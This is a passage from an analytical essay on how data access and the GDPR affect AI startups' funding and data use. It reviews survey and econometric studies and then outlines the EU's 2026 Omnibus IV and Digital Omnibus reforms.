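This is a sensible warning to anyone who expects a public dataset to give a particular startup an edge. But sharing data could still help startups as a group. Suppose ten startups want to detect fraudulent invoices, and only one has an exclusive archive. Investors back that one, and a regression correctly shows that exclusive data goes with more funding. If a new law opened the archive to all ten, the first startup would lose its advantage, but several of the others might now be able to launch a product. Total funding could rise or fall. We can't tell which by comparing startups under the existing rules, because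 part of what one firm gains from exclusivity may be a loss to its rivals.

The sample also leaves out founders who gave up because they could not get data, the people such a law might help most. The 2018 survey, from which Bessen and colleagues judged that data was not a barrier to entry in many markets, left them out too.

Advocates of mandatory sharing may also have a different goal. Goos and Savona described a proposal by Graef and Prüfer, in the same special issue, to make data-intensive firms share data with each other so that a market does not tip towards a single dominant company. A new European agency, the national competition authorities, or both would enforce the rules. Such a policy could keep markets competitive without increasing the venture capital that the average startup raises. Startups would keep exclusive use of their own data if only dominant platforms had to share, but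 they could lose the advantage that Bessen and colleagues found if the rules covered them too.

Evidence from China suggests that outside data can help AI firms develop products. *Data-intensive innovation and the state* (2022) examined facial recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. Some contracts gave access to much more surveillance video than others, and the companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software. Companies had to win a contract to get the video, so their competitors could not simply download it. The companies might have gained less if the agencies had given the video to everyone.

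## Later evidence and the rules on AI, 2022 to 2026

By 2024, when the AI startup survey reached its sixth round, a startup no longer had to train a model from scratch. It could rent a large language model that a bigger company had trained on public text and adapt it to a particular job. Impink and colleagues, who reported on this round without Bessen, argued that this made access to data a more important source of advantage. Competitors can rent the same model, so a startup has to stand out through the data it adds.

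A company can add data to an existing model in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand insurance claims and the decisions that experienced staff made on them. Retrieval-augmented generation leaves the weights unchanged and keeps an insurer's documents in a searchable database. When an employee asks whether a policy covers a burst pipe, the software finds the relevant clauses and passes them to the model with the question.

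If a policyholder demands erasure under the GDPR, the startup can quickly delete a document from a database, but removing the influence of one claim from a fine-tuned model may require retraining it. A startup that keeps a database for a single insurer also fits the role of a processor, while one that fine-tunes a shared model on several insurers' claims is probably a controller.

The 2024 questionnaire asked whether customers could tailor the product with their own training data, and whether the startup had the right to pool data from different customers. Startups that offered tailoring were less likely to have that right, but the correlation was only −0.17, so one answer accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Impink and colleagues called the correlation significant and gave its "SD" as 0.84, probably a slip for 0.084.

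They also theorized that these arrangements might lead customers to take stakes in startups or buy them outright. A startup and its customer cannot settle in advance who pays if the model fails, or who gains if the customer's data improves it, and common ownership avoids both disputes. But the startups' answers about acquisition had no significant correlation with their answers about tailoring or pooling, so the survey does not yet support this idea.

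Impink and colleagues reported that 83% of respondents trained on customer data and 37% considered training data the most important factor in their success. Both figures come from earlier survey rounds, so they can't show whether language models have changed where startups get their data. Impink and colleagues attributed the 2022 funding result to customer data rather than startups' own data, and concluded from it that a lack of data can stop startups from growing. This is compatible with the 2018 finding that many startups could enter the market without much data of their own.

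### US investment in European startups

The surveys could not compare the same market before and after the GDPR. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, did this with 97,717 investment deals from 2014 to 2019. They counted the deals each month in 24 European countries, including Britain, and in every US state. They then estimated this equation:

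$$\text{deals}_{st} = \exp\left(\alpha_s + \alpha_t + \delta X_{st} + \beta_1(\text{EU}_s \times \text{Enact}_t) + \beta_2(\text{EU}_s \times \text{Rollout}_t)\right)$$

*s* is a country or US state and *t* is a month. The two α terms control for lasting differences between places and for shocks that hit everywhere in the same month, and *X* covers local economic conditions such as unemployment. The coefficient β₁ measures any change in Europe relative to the United States after the EU passed the law in April 2016, and β₂ measures the change after it took effect in May 2018.

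European deals led by US investors fell by 21% (β₂ = −0.231, e^−0.231 ≈ 0.79; 95% confidence interval about 11% to 29%) relative to US deals led by European investors. Jia and colleagues found no significant change between the law's passage and its start date, and no sign that the two series had been diverging before 2016. European deals led by European investors fell by 13%, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

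The gap was widest in the first ten months, when it reached 26%, and had narrowed to about 15% by the end of 2019. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European partner, who could presumably judge a startup's compliance more easily. The size of this shift is doubtful, because Jia and colleagues described it as 37 percent in one place and 37 percentage points in another, but their probit coefficient of 0.206 implies a rise of about 8 percentage points at most.

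US-led deals appear to have fallen more for data-related startups (about 25%) than for other startups (about 15%). But the two estimates differ by 0.13, with a standard error of roughly the same size if we treat them as independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The data-related category also includes startups tagged "apps", "social media" or "e-commerce" as well as "AI", so the results do not isolate AI startups.

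NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the study, put the fall in US investment at about $1.6 billion a year. Jia and colleagues reached this figure by taking 10% of the total invested in European deals that had at least one US investor. That total includes money from European partners, and the 10% estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

Using US startups as the comparison group could bias the estimate in either direction. The GDPR also binds American startups that sell to people in Europe, which would make the measured gap too small. If European investors responded to the law by putting more money into American startups, the gap would be too large.

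This study makes the before-and-after comparison that Bessen and colleagues lacked, and it measures investment, which their survey's GDPR questions did not cover. It is also relevant to their 2022 funding result, because they measured funding from January 2019, when US investors were still holding back from Europe. But their matching separated American from European startups, so this pullback is unlikely to explain the advantage they found for proprietary data.

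### How much data firms store

Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, and three co-authors measured firms' use of data directly. Their 2024 paper *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, the study that Walsh described, used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. They compared the provider's European customers with similar American ones before and after the GDPR. European firms stored 26% less data and processed 15% less relative to the American firms.

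Demirer and his co-authors then converted these changes into a cost. In their model, a firm produces useful information from data and computing power, and each is worth little without the other, so a firm cuts back on both when data becomes more expensive. European firms behaved as if the cost of data had risen by 20% on average. That figure reflects costs such as legal advice and the risk of a fine, as well as storage.

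The survey recorded whether a startup had deleted any data, while the cloud records show how much less data firms kept. But the 26% is not the share of data that firms deleted. If a European firm's storage grew by 11% while a similar American firm's grew by 50%, the European firm would end up with 26% less data without having deleted any.

Like the survey answers, storage volumes don't measure how useful the missing data was. The provider's customers include many kinds of firms, and AI startups may have given up more or less data than the average customer. They need data more than most firms do, so they might try harder to keep it, but those that train on personal data also face more legal risk.

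### Benefits the studies do not measure

Neither study puts a value on what people gain when companies hold less information about them, such as less harm when hackers break in. Johnson's 2023 review found that most economic research on the GDPR had documented harm to firms, but that privacy had also improved in some measurable ways. A full assessment would have to weigh such gains against the lost investment, and none of the research on startups does this.

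The effect on innovation is also uncertain. In a 2026 paper from Fraunhofer, Martin and von Grafenstein doubted that more data necessarily brings more innovation. A firm that stores a quarter less data, mostly because it stops keeping old web logs, can develop just as many products. The German business surveys they reviewed found no fall in total innovation output up to 2020, which is consistent with their doubt. Their doubt is less convincing for a startup that loses the rare cases it most needs to train its model. Demirer and his co-authors measured data and computing, not new products, so their results can't show which situation is more common.

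### Privacy law and opening up large firms

People in policy debates have mostly cited these findings as evidence of privacy law's drawbacks. Reason Foundation used the 2020 survey to illustrate how the GDPR constrains AI startups. Jia and colleagues connected their results to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which named regulatory burdens on young technology firms as one cause of Europe's gap with the United States. Two of the four authors, Jia and Wagman, disclosed support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

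Bessen's main proposal concerns large firms more than privacy law. In *The New Goliaths*, he argued that they should open up their technology and data to others. IBM set one precedent in 1969 when, under antitrust pressure, it began selling software separately from its computers, which made room for independent software companies. Amazon set another by turning its internal computing systems into a service that any company can rent.

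This is somewhat at odds with the 2022 paper, in which he and his co-authors doubted that shared data would bring more AI startups into the market. The conflict is mostly over data. A startup that rents Amazon's servers can still offer investors the advantage of exclusive training data, which it would lose if it built on data that Amazon has to share with everyone. But Bessen's book is about how technology spreads through the whole economy, and ordinary firms and their customers could benefit from more openness even if the average startup raised no more money.

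Large technology firms sell access to their language models and computing power but keep the customer data from their own platforms, so this opening for startups may be only partial. Impink and colleagues judged that these firms hold far more data than startups can collect.

### The EU's proposed changes

The EU is revising the GDPR through two separate packages, neither of which had taken effect by early December 2026. Omnibus IV, the one closer to adoption, would change the rules on record-keeping. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), would extend the exemption for organisations with fewer than 250 employees to those with fewer than 1,000, and would no longer limit it to occasional processing. Organisations would still have to keep records of processing that is likely to pose a high risk.

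The Commission originally wanted to set the limit for the package's new category of mid-sized companies at 750 employees, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026). Parliament approved the regulation on 24 November by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. The Council, which represents the member states, must still formally adopt it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication.

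The higher employee limit will make little difference to AI startups, since most of those in the surveys had 50 employees or fewer. The end of the "occasional" condition matters more, because a startup that trains on customers' invoices every week could stop keeping formal records unless the processing was high-risk. A startup would still need records if it analysed health data on a large scale or if its main business involved monitoring people on a large scale. If only one of its products involved high-risk processing, the startup would generally need records for that product alone.

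Omnibus IV could reduce some of the burdens in the 2020 survey, namely the resources that startups divert to compliance and perhaps the hours of whoever handles it. Startups would still have to delete the same data, because the limits on purpose and storage would not change. They would also need to know what data they hold to answer erasure requests, so many may still keep some kind of record.

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, deals directly with training data. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). A new article would state that firms may process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, notes that many providers already rely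 on this basis but its use has been legally disputed.

Startups would mainly gain certainty. People would keep the right to object to the use of their data, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Firms would still have to pass the usual test for legitimate interests. A separate exception would allow some use of sensitive data in developing AI, with safeguards that the member states added, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

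The Commission had also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which could have taken some datasets outside the GDPR. This might have helped startups that receive customer records with the names replaced by codes. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the new definition and proposed standards for this coding instead. Europe's data protection authorities had also opposed the definition.

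The Digital Omnibus could lead some startups to keep records they would otherwise delete because they were unsure of their legal basis. But permission under the GDPR does not override a contract. In 2018, only 52% of startups using customer data had the right to reuse it for other purposes, and the new article would not give that right to the rest. Large platforms could also rely on the article for their much bigger stores of data, so clearer rules might do little to help startups catch up.

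Privacy campaigners object to the change itself. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian group noyb called it "digital expropriation" and said it created massive loopholes for AI. According to White, Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, criticised the Commission's original proposals for a different reason, arguing that they would create more problems than they solved.

The member states also want the Commission to report on whether the requirements are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms, according to Rudl. That report could include the figures on hours and money that the Bessen group's surveys lacked. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can start only after that.
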